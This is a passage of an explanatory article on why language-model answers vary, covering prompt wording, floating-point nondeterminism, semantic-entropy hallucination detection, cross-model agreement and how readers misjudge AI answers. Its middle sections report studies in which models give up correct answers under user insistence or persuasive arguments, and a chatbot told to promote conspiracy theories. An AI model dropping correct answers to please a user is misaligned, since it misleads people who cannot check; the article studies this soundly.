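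Romanou and colleagues checked whether their changes altered the meaning of the questions. A language model judged 2,400 examples of the riskiest kinds, such as typing errors and deleted words, and found only five in which the change had removed or altered information needed for the answer, such as a broken "greater than" or a damaged formula. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their judgments matched the model's 94% of the time. So altered meaning can't explain much of the effect in their data. But their criterion is only that the right answer stays the same, so a question full of typing errors passes even though people would find it harder to read too.

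Rigid scoring is more of a concern. Sadrieh scored the same models in two ways. When the models had to write out an answer, the gap between the best and worst wordings ranged from 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B to 57% for Llama 3.2 1B. When Sadrieh only checked which of the listed answers a model rated most probable, the gap narrowed for all four models. Much of the variation therefore came from how the models expressed an answer, not from which answer they rated highest. Sadrieh prefers the written test because a deployed model has to write its answers. That is a good reason for a developer, but the probability test is more relevant to someone asking about a drug dose.

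The objection is partly right. It weakens the most dramatic figures, especially those for small models and odd formats. But it doesn't explain why wording accounts for a quarter or more of the variance in commercial models, unless formatting failures are common in those models too. Their small losses from padding suggest they aren't.

### Vague questions

Rewording also matters when it makes a request less specific. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions, from coding tasks to creative writing, and had a model rewrite each one ten times. A second model answered all 132,000 versions, and a third scored the answers out of 100. Instructions with higher average scores had more consistent ones:

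average score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The formula predicts an average of 88 for an instruction whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, and 72 for one with a standard deviation of 20. It accounts for 70% of the variation between instructions.

Part of what Xie and colleagues call a scaling law is arithmetic. Scores can't exceed 100, so the scores for an instruction that averages 95 have little room to vary. Some of the rewrites also deliberately changed the task by adding irrelevant background or vague words such as "roughly", so they measure more than instability.

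Their practical result is more convincing. The instructions that scored well and consistently used technical terms and explicit directions especially often. For example, "Check the inputs" could refer to the type of data or to whether the values make sense, while "Validate function parameters" refers to a standard programming task. When a program rewrote coding prompts in this more specific style, variation in the scores fell by 40.7%. The near-tie account would explain this, because precise wording separates interpretations that a vague question leaves close together. But asking a precise question takes some knowledge, so beginners may get less stable answers than experts from the same model.

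### Pressure in a conversation

Earlier turns of a conversation can shift the scores just as a paraphrase can. If a user wrongly writes "No, it was 1989", attention heads can copy the false date. An assistant has to be open to correction, because users are sometimes right, but it fails when it drops a correct answer even though the user has given no evidence.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested what happens after a model gives in to pressure and adopts a false answer. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in two wordings. They then contradicted the model, confidently stated a false answer, insisted on it and finally appealed to an authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, they saved the conversation and continued it in several separate ways.

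Llama 3.2 3B gave in under pressure on 96% of the questions and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 93%, so they score about equally on that measure alone. But when the researchers asked again in the same conversation, Llama was right in only 24 of 300 cases, while the DeepSeek model was right in all 62. In a new conversation, Llama was right in 267 of the 300. The pressure hadn't changed its weights, so it could still recall most of the facts.

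A closer test reused 46 conversations in which Llama had given in, changing only the history before the final question. Llama gave 16 correct answers with the full history, 32 with only the original question and its correct answer, and 42 with only the question and a neutral acknowledgement. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were too small to rule out chance.

Starting a new chat is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not always solve the problem. Dutta and colleagues also tested six open models that companies host online, from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. In 87 cases where these models gave in, they then answered correctly 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one.

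Ignoring the conversation can also cause errors. When a model reversed its answer, the researchers had software ask the question again in two new conversations and accept the result only if both answers matched. This reduced the number of false answers that persisted from 2 in 200 to none. But in a separate test where the user's correction was right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to zero, because the new conversations left out the correction. A model that never changed its answer when challenged would also reject valid corrections.

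How often a model gives in when contradicted also depends on how the contradiction is worded. When Dutta and colleagues replaced their standard contradiction with 12 others, the rate of giving in fell by an average of 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B and 22 for Llama 3.2 3B. A figure such as "the model gives in 96% of the time" therefore applies only to the wording that was tested.

Some models don't settle on either answer. *Study*, Kelley's University of Arizona announcement of research in *Scientific Reports*, describes models that alternately accepted and rejected the same false statement during a long conversation. Marvin Slepian, the cardiologist who led the research, calls this "reverberation". The answer a user gets then depends on when the conversation ends. A near tie between the two answers would produce this behaviour, because each new message could change which one is more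 likely. It would also fit the study's finding that all seven models were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics.

Slepian said that the same flaws remained after three years of research. The models in the study are old, however, ranging from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025. Its ranking of DeepSeek as the most persuadable model is also doubtful, because it resulted mainly from DeepSeek's tendency to reply with sarcasm, which the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

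### Newer models resist better

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of arguments without social pressure. They had a model write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked the question without the argument. If the answer was right, they showed the argument and asked again. They did this with seven models and 2,052 MMLU questions.

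Two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, abandoned their correct answers 97.3% and 75.8% of the time, respectively. The rate was 23.4% for GPT-5.1, 23.0% for Gemma 4 26B and 17.5% for Qwen3.5 35B. Size helped within the Qwen3.5 family, where the rate fell from 64.3% for the smallest model to 17.5% for the largest. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model (39.3%) abandoned its correct answers about half as often as the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

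Models changed their answers more often when they were told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. The rate rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.1's rose to 30.4%. This makes a model's own earlier mistakes more hazardous in a long conversation.

Nikeghbal and colleagues switched reasoning off, so these rates may overstate the problem for models that reason before answering. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that most of the nine reasoning models tested were significantly more resistant to pressure than conventional ones, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and social conformity accounted for half of the failures. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit of chatbots on popular films and novels. Claude was the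 most resistant to a user's nudging, but no model was fully consistent in judging true and false statements that it had written itself.

The improvement is large, but a model that drops one in five correct answers after a bad argument is still easy to mislead. This also limits what users can learn by pushing back, because the answer the model gives up may well have been right.

### Training models to ignore wording

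Developers could try to remove the problem by training a model on many wordings of each task, but Sadrieh found that these wordings partly work against each other. Each training example produces a gradient that indicates how to adjust every weight. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings of the same example produced gradients in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as standard training does, reduced their strength by about a fifth.

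Sadrieh adapted two existing methods for combining separately trained models. Prompt-TIES drops the smallest adjustments, then averages only those with the more common sign for each weight. If three wordings would change a weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2, the ordinary average is about +0.17, but averaging only the two positive adjustments gives +0.35. Prompt-DARE works similarly but drops adjustments at random.

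On the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, these methods roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question. The smaller model was also at its most accurate with them, while the larger one lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared on two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained those with LoRA, a technique that needs less computing power because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. He suspects that adjustments to the additional weights can't be combined so simply, so it is unclear whether the methods would work on a large model if all its weights were trained.

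Model size made more difference than the training method. The lowest variance was 0.06 on the small models and below 0.03 on the 8-billion-parameter models. Simply mixing many wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but didn't make answers to individual questions much more consistent.

More consistent answers weren't always more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama 3.2 1B had been especially unstable after ordinary training with mixed wordings. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

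## What repeated answers reveal about errors

An answer can also change when the prompt stays the same. Sampling causes most of this variation. Developers can make the random draws repeat by starting the random-number generator from the same number, called the *seed*, or avoid them by setting the temperature to zero. Even then, the same prompt sometimes gets different answers.

### Rounding and other people's requests

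Computers round most numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

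A model performs a huge number of such additions for every token, and their order can vary even though the program is fixed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the usual explanation for this is mostly wrong for language models. That explanation was that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many sums at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. But multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU gives exactly the same result, and nothing in a model's ordinary operation depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

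The order of additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server handles several users' requests together in a *batch*. The software splits long sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip working, which changes the order of additions. Users can't see how many other requests the server is handling, so the resulting changes look random to them.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference is not the kind of instability that matters for trust.

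Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In the second run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it chose "have". Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such shifts in probability in four small models. The shifts were similar in size for probabilities between 10% and 90%, and much smaller near 0% and 100%. The formula for two competing answers predicts roughly this pattern. Changing the gap between their logits by 0.05 moves a probability of 50% by about 1.2 percentage points, but moves a probability of 99% by only 0.05 points. Rounding will therefore hardly ever change an answer that the model gives a probability of 99%, whether that answer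 is true or false.

Long responses are more likely to change between setups, because each token is another chance for a near tie that rounding can flip. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, or nearly three problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives much shorter answers, the standard deviation was 1.71 points. With 32-bit numbers, which round far less, each model's score was the same in all 12 setups.

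### What identical runs would fix

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 responses about Feynman were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses instead of 26, even after some optimisation. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, have adopted the new routines, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34%.

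Companies that serve many users have a further reason to hesitate, because if one request in a batch needs reproducible output, all the others have to go through the slower routines too. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), this cut the server's output by 56%. The paper proposes checking and redoing only the requests that need reproducible output, and suggests that the slowdown may be why people mostly use reproducible inference for debugging and verification.

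*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed controls variation from sampling, while the new routines control variation from rounding. Anyone who wants identical runs at a normal temperature therefore needs both. Identical runs make the cause of an error easier to find. For example, a hospital that finds a wrong dose in a summary could rerun the same request and get the same error.

Making a model's answers reproducible does not make them more accurate. Suppose a model gives 1987 a probability of 40%, 1989 35% and 1991 25%. If it always picks the most probable date and rounding differences are eliminated, it will return 1987 every time, although by its own probabilities that date is more likely wrong than right. With sampling, two answers would differ about 65% of the time, so removing the variation also removes a warning sign. The answer can still change when the question is reworded,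 because a paraphrase is a different input.

### Semantic entropy

Several methods for detecting hallucinations use this warning sign. The best known is semantic entropy, presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). One of the paper's examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", about a cancer drug. A model sometimes gave the right answer, a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D, a different mutation that would have looked just as expert on its own.

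The software first samples several answers to the same question, usually ten. It then puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. A language model, or a smaller program trained to judge implication, makes these comparisons. Finally, the software calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups:

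semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

In the simplest version, p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If ten answers split 5/3/2, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which add up to 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the highest possible value. Ten identical answers give zero, even if all ten are false.

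The full version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its answers. The simple version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on chatbots that don't provide probabilities, and it did about as well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions and six models from 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.790, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Entropy calculated without grouping, which counts every new phrasing as a sign of doubt, scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. Those models are obsolete, but the method doesn't depend on any particular model, and researchers still compare new methods against it.

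Longer texts need an extra step. For biographies written by GPT-4, software split each text into separate claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and the software measured how well the new answers matched the claim. Asking for the whole biography again would have been less useful, because a second version might cover the person's family where the first covered their career.

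The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer. Whether the exact day matters depends on why someone is asking, and the answers don't include that information.

### Errors that don't vary

A more serious gap is that entropy can be zero when the answer is false. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated how common these errors are. For each wrong answer a model gave with greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. If all 16 meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent.

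They did this with nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a large one gets 15 wrong, and each gives consistent wrong answers to ten. The large model is more accurate, but repeating the questions would miss two-thirds of its errors, compared with a quarter of the small model's. The tested models date from 2024, but the pattern fits the SimpleQA results from February 2026, in which a consistency check missed roughly two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's errors.

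In the four models Tan and colleagues used for this part of the study, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about chance level and often worse. This follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. Their entropy is about zero, so correct answers can only match it or have higher entropy.

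The results for other kinds of detector are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error does not guarantee that they will fail. Classifiers trained on a model's internal states scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. So the model's internal states for self-consistent errors are also more like those for right answers, though not identical.

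Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied the effect of different prompts and found more than 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination. They similarly concluded that detectors respond to consistency, not correctness. A good score from such a detector therefore means that the model would probably give the same answer again. How far to trust that answer depends on how many of the model's stable answers are true, which the detector can't measure.

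### The rewording test

Kim and colleagues repeat a question and also vary its wording. They audited 91 papers, partly to see whether other researchers had tried this. Of those papers, 40% defined hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as a contradiction within a response. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty.

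They followed 31 of the papers further. About 14 of these concluded that models need outside knowledge to correct their errors, but about ten of the 14 never checked whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would be enough. Yet 19 of the 24 first authors surveyed named the difference between lacking a fact and misapplying it as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations.

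The test starts with a question that the model has answered wrongly. The researchers ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with several instructions and five sampling settings. They then give the question one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one of the answers is right.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no answer is right, but the model admits doubt at least once.
- *Confabulation*: every answer is wrong and confident.

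The first name comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They have the right information but don't use it when the question is worded that way.

Kim and colleagues' use of "confabulation" is easy to confuse with that of Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* paper, where the word means an arbitrary error that changes from run to run. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, still uses the older sense. Suppose the right answer is 1987. A model that answers 1989 to every wording of the question has an entropy of zero, while one that gives a different wrong year each time has a very high entropy. Kim and colleagues would call both errors confabulations because 1987 never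 appears, but Farquhar and colleagues would use the word only for the second. If 1987 appears once among the wrong years, Kim and colleagues would call the error a semantic illusion, while Farquhar and colleagues would still call it a confabulation.

### Fourteen methods on three kinds of error

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from SimpleQA and the trivia set TriviaQA. They gave the methods only the original questions, not the paraphrases or the labels.

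The researchers labelled the errors twice. The first time, all the instructions asked only for a short answer. The second time, the researchers added an instruction that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know." In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage without the added instruction and the second is the percentage with it. The last two rows are averages for the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates.

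| | Semantic illusions | Confabulations | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors | 62 → 64 | 36 → 4 | 2 → 32 |
| Share that detectors missed | 35.6 → 35.9 | 34.2 → 50.4 | 22.9 → 30.8 |
| Share of flagged errors that methods corrected | 29.5 → 30.4 | 3.9 → 2.2 | 0.0 → 0.4 |

The fall in confabulations from 36% to 4% shows that some prompt can draw out the model's doubt in most of these cases. It doesn't show that a user who adds the invitation once will usually see that doubt, because a single admission in any of the test conditions is enough to move a question out of the confabulation class. A model that gives nine confident wrong answers and one "I don't know" counts as having expressed uncertainty.

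The few confabulations that remain are false answers that the model asserts even when it has permission to decline, and the uncertainty-based detectors missed half of them on average. That average is imprecise because results varied widely across the seven methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points, so one or two methods could account for much of the rise from 34.2% to 50.4%. The gap in correction is more reliable. The methods corrected 29.5% of the illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations, with a standard deviation of about 7 points for both figures.

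Methods that look for words of doubt in the answer were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, which contain no such words. Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, those that use the model's internal states found confabulations best. Only methods that supply outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. That share is low for errors that should come from missing facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often doesn't contain the fact the model lacks.

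### Lucky guesses

The labels are supposed to separate facts that a model can reach from facts that it can't. But one right answer is enough for the label "semantic illusion", and a model that guesses will sometimes be right. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one right answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over 30 tries it is 79%, so the test would usually count the fact as one the model can reach, even though the model is only guessing.

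Kim and colleagues call the share of confabulations they report an upper limit, because more tries can change a question's label from confabulation to illusion but never the reverse. They also checked that the paraphrases don't make the right answer more probable on average. This rules out accidental hints, but the model could still have given some right answers by luck.

Two of their other results help show how much luck matters. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30. If most illusions were guesses with a 5% chance of being right, many more would have appeared as the number of paraphrases grew, so such guesses can't explain all the illusions. However, for a typical illusion, Gemma gave the right answer in only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama in 13%. That is far better than guessing would do on a birthday, but about what chance would give on a question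 with six to eight plausible answers, such as which of several composers wrote a piece. A stricter test would require the right answer to appear more often than any wrong one.

The low percentages also make the correction results less surprising. A single random rewording of the question would fix a typical illusion 13% to 17% of the time and would never fix a confabulation. Kim and colleagues argue that the gap between the two classes isn't built into the definition, because the methods never saw the paraphrases. But a question is an illusion only if the model sometimes gives the right answer, so almost any change to how the model answers has some chance of producing it.

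The test is still useful to a developer who has a list of questions and correct answers. If rewording the questions fixes many of the errors, clearer instructions may be cheaper than a search system. A user has no such list, so if they ask for a date in ten different wordings and get two right answers and eight wrong ones, they can't tell which are right.

It is also unclear whether the proportions hold in today's best models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are small, and Kim and colleagues tried larger or different models only to check that the labels stabilise. If unstable errors become rarer as models grow, as Tan and colleagues found, semantic illusions should make up a smaller share of the remaining errors.

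### Agreement between models

A second model can catch some of the errors that one model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this difference in a detector that also passes each answer through a second model and reads that model's internal states. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC of their classifiers from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

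Comparing the models' answers is simpler. Naser (2026) tested this on references in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Ten models without web search produced 69,557 citations in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and software searched three scholarly databases for each one. It found a match 16.5% of the time when only one model gave a title, 87.4% when two did, and 95.6% when three or more did.

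Repetition by a single model also worked well here. Titles that appeared in only one of three runs matched 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. This is much better than Tan and colleagues' work on short answers would suggest. The likely reason is that a model can invent a title in countless ways, so it rarely invents the same one twice. By contrast, a question about which country won a tournament has only a few plausible answers, so the same wrong one can easily come up twice.

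Some of the improvement may not come from agreement itself. In one part of the study, every model chose five papers from the same list. Models that choose from the same list will often agree, and their choices will be real papers. Naser doesn't state whether the agreement figures leave these prompts out. The overall totals evidently include them, since about 42% of references in the whole dataset had no confirmed match, compared with 55.0% of references to classic papers and 74.1% of references to recent ones when models had to cite from memory. The 95.6% may be too high for references that models recall unaided.

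The matching was also strict. More than half of the citations Naser counts as hallucinated resembled a real paper, but not closely enough for a confirmed match. Two models are unlikely to garble a title in the same way, so requiring agreement partly selects for accurately copied citations. The models were mostly small or mid-sized versions from 2024 and 2025, so the 16.5% can't be used to estimate the rate for the newest ones, which rarely invent references.

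Agreement is strong evidence only if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each model is right on 60% of questions, and when it is wrong, it picks one of 20 false answers at random. Two models will both be right 36% of the time and give the same false answer 0.8% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 98% of cases. When three models all agree, they are right in 99.9% of cases.

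Now suppose that on one question in ten, all the models have learned the same false claim from a widely copied web page. They still err independently on the rest. When two models agree, their answer is now right only 75% of the time. When three agree, the agreement looks more convincing, but their answer is right only 66% of the time. This is because requiring a third model to agree rules out many questions that the first two answered correctly, but none on which they share the false claim.

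The overlap in models' training data is hard to measure because companies don't publish that data, but they all draw heavily on the same public web. Naser's data show that related models produce similar references. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of the titles that either of them gave, and two Llama 4 models shared 31%, while most pairs shared between 15% and 25%. Agreement between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between models from different companies, though even those may have been trained on the same mistake.

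Agreement also favours highly cited papers. The median citation count for GPT-5-mini's confirmed papers was 1,036, and the lowest median for any model was 359, while Naser puts the usual median in these fields at 50 to 100. A researcher who keeps only the references that three models agree on will lose real papers that only one of them recalled. Those papers are likely to be less well known, so the researcher is less likely to have come across them already.

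## Why people who cannot check an answer are misled

Repeating a question or comparing several models' answers can expose some errors, but many people ask only one model, and only once. They then have to decide whether to trust the answer or look further, often on a subject they know little about.

### When checking pays

Suppose a model's answer is right with probability p. Acting on a wrong answer costs the reader c, while checking costs v and always catches an error. Someone who never checks loses (1 − p)c per answer on average, and someone who always checks loses v. Checking therefore pays when

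v < (1 − p)c

A more accurate model can let more errors through if its accuracy leads people to stop checking. Suppose a lawyer spends $5 worth of time looking up each citation, and each invented citation in a court filing costs her $1,000. Checking saves her money as long as the model invents more than 0.5% of its citations. If it invents 0.6%, a thousand citations include about six invented ones, and she catches them all. If the next version invents only 0.4%, checking costs more than it saves, so she stops, and about four invented citations in a thousand reach the court.

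On these figures she is right to stop checking, because checking all thousand citations would cost $5,000 and four errors cost her only $4,000. But real readers seldom have the right figures. They don't know p and may overestimate it. Part of c may fall on other people, such as a client, or a judge who searches for a case that doesn't exist. v depends on what the reader already knows. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, while someone without legal training may not know where to look or whether a real case supports the argument.

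Checks can also miss errors. If a check catches only a share d of them, it is worth doing when v < d(1 − p)c, where v is the effort of checking, p is the probability that the answer is correct, and c is the harm from a wrong answer. A patient who rereads a model's explanation of a blood test and decides that it sounds sensible has done a check with d close to zero. Rereading takes almost no effort, but it may leave the patient more confident than before.

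### One wrong claim among twenty

Useful answers usually contain several claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a report of 20 claims has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of containing no errors. For a report of 100 claims, the chance is 13%.

Spot checks don't help much. If a reader checks five of the 20 claims and finds them all correct, the chance that the whole report is right rises from 67% to 74%. If the report contains exactly one error, a random check of five claims misses it three times out of four.

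Knowing which claims are doubtful would help readers far more than knowing a model's average accuracy. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are certain to be right and the other 10% each have an 80% chance of being right, for an average of 98%. If checking an answer costs $5 and an error costs $200, a reader who knows only the average won't check anything and will lose an average of $4 per answer. A reader who could recognise the doubtful tenth would check only those answers and catch every error, for an average of 50 cents per answer. So it matters a great deal whether people can tell a doubtful answer from a reliable one by reading it.

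### What readers go by

People mostly can't tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probabilities that the models computed for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations did not include it.

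Participants also tended to overestimate how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this. To get a wide spread of model confidence, the researchers picked a set on which the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to easier questions might reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of correct answers.

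In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", which is not a meaningful difference. Phrases such as "I am not sure" did lower people's confidence, so readers respond sensibly to doubt when the text expresses it.

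In the multiple-choice tests, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they did slightly worse than the model, getting 33% of those questions right compared with its 39%. These models are long obsolete, but the result mainly reflects how readers judge answers, and newer models write at least as fluently.

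A chatbot's tone also affects how much people trust it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to help test what they presented as a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list and got a false answer, for example that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found these answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

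When the system offered a way to check the answer, nearly half of the participants used it. The share may well be lower in ordinary use, where a person might read dozens of answers a day with no button for checking them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also gave people fact-checking tools and found that some always checked while others never did. They attribute the decision to the user's characteristics. If so, people follow a habit that suits only some questions, rather than working out v, p and c for each answer.

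People can also come away with a good impression of a conversation in which the answers were false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed either to promote the theory or to debunk it. People who talked to the promoting version rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and afterwards reported greater trust in AI. These falsehoods were deliberate rather than hallucinated, but a reader sees a fluent and helpful reply in both cases.

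### Medical questions from the public

People who know too little to judge an answer may also know too little to ask the question well. Reiter's *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* discusses a randomised trial of chatbots as medical assistants, in which members of the public acted out health scenarios and tried to identify a relevant condition. Their success rate was 42–54% with GPT-4o, 39–50% with Llama 3 and 34–40% with Command R+. A control group that used other means, such as Google, did better, at 55–67%.

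The same models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, so they had enough medical knowledge, and much of the accuracy was lost in the conversation. Reiter points out that family doctors often find getting accurate information from patients the hardest part of a diagnosis. A patient may leave out the one symptom that matters because they lack the medical training to recognize its importance. A test that gives a model complete case descriptions would miss this problem.

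All three models date from 2024, so these percentages can't be applied to current assistants. Reiter accepts that newer models may do better, but wants to see experiments with people before believing it. The participants were also acting, and real patients might do better because they know their own symptoms and have more reason to be careful.

### Invented references in published research

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025, even though scientists should be among the hardest people to mislead about references. They can look up a title in seconds, and reviewers and editors read their work before a journal publishes it. Three of the collections, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published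 journal articles.

The researchers searched for 111 million references in scholarly databases and Google Scholar. Some references have always been impossible to match because their titles are garbled or no database covers their sources, so the researchers used the share that went unmatched before chatbots became popular as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. The annual total assumes that the trends up to August continued until December.

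A baseline can't prove that chatbots caused the rise, since other citation habits may also have changed. But the excess is larger in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance, and in fields where such wording is common. The estimate also leaves out cases where an author cites a real paper for something it doesn't contain. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common and much harder to detect.

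Most of the affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Spot checks often miss errors spread this thinly. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random will miss it seven times out of eight.

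Less experienced authors are more likely to cite papers that don't exist. In arXiv, last authors on papers with such references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on similar papers without them. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27%. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because younger researchers take up new tools faster and because people who know less of the literature find it harder to notice a false title. In the formula, v is higher for them.

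Peer review caught few of the errors. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Reviewers know the literature, but a false reference in someone else's paper barely affects them. Checking is also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries for works that don't exist, because other papers cite them. A hurried author who searches for such a title will find a result and may take it as proof that the work exists.

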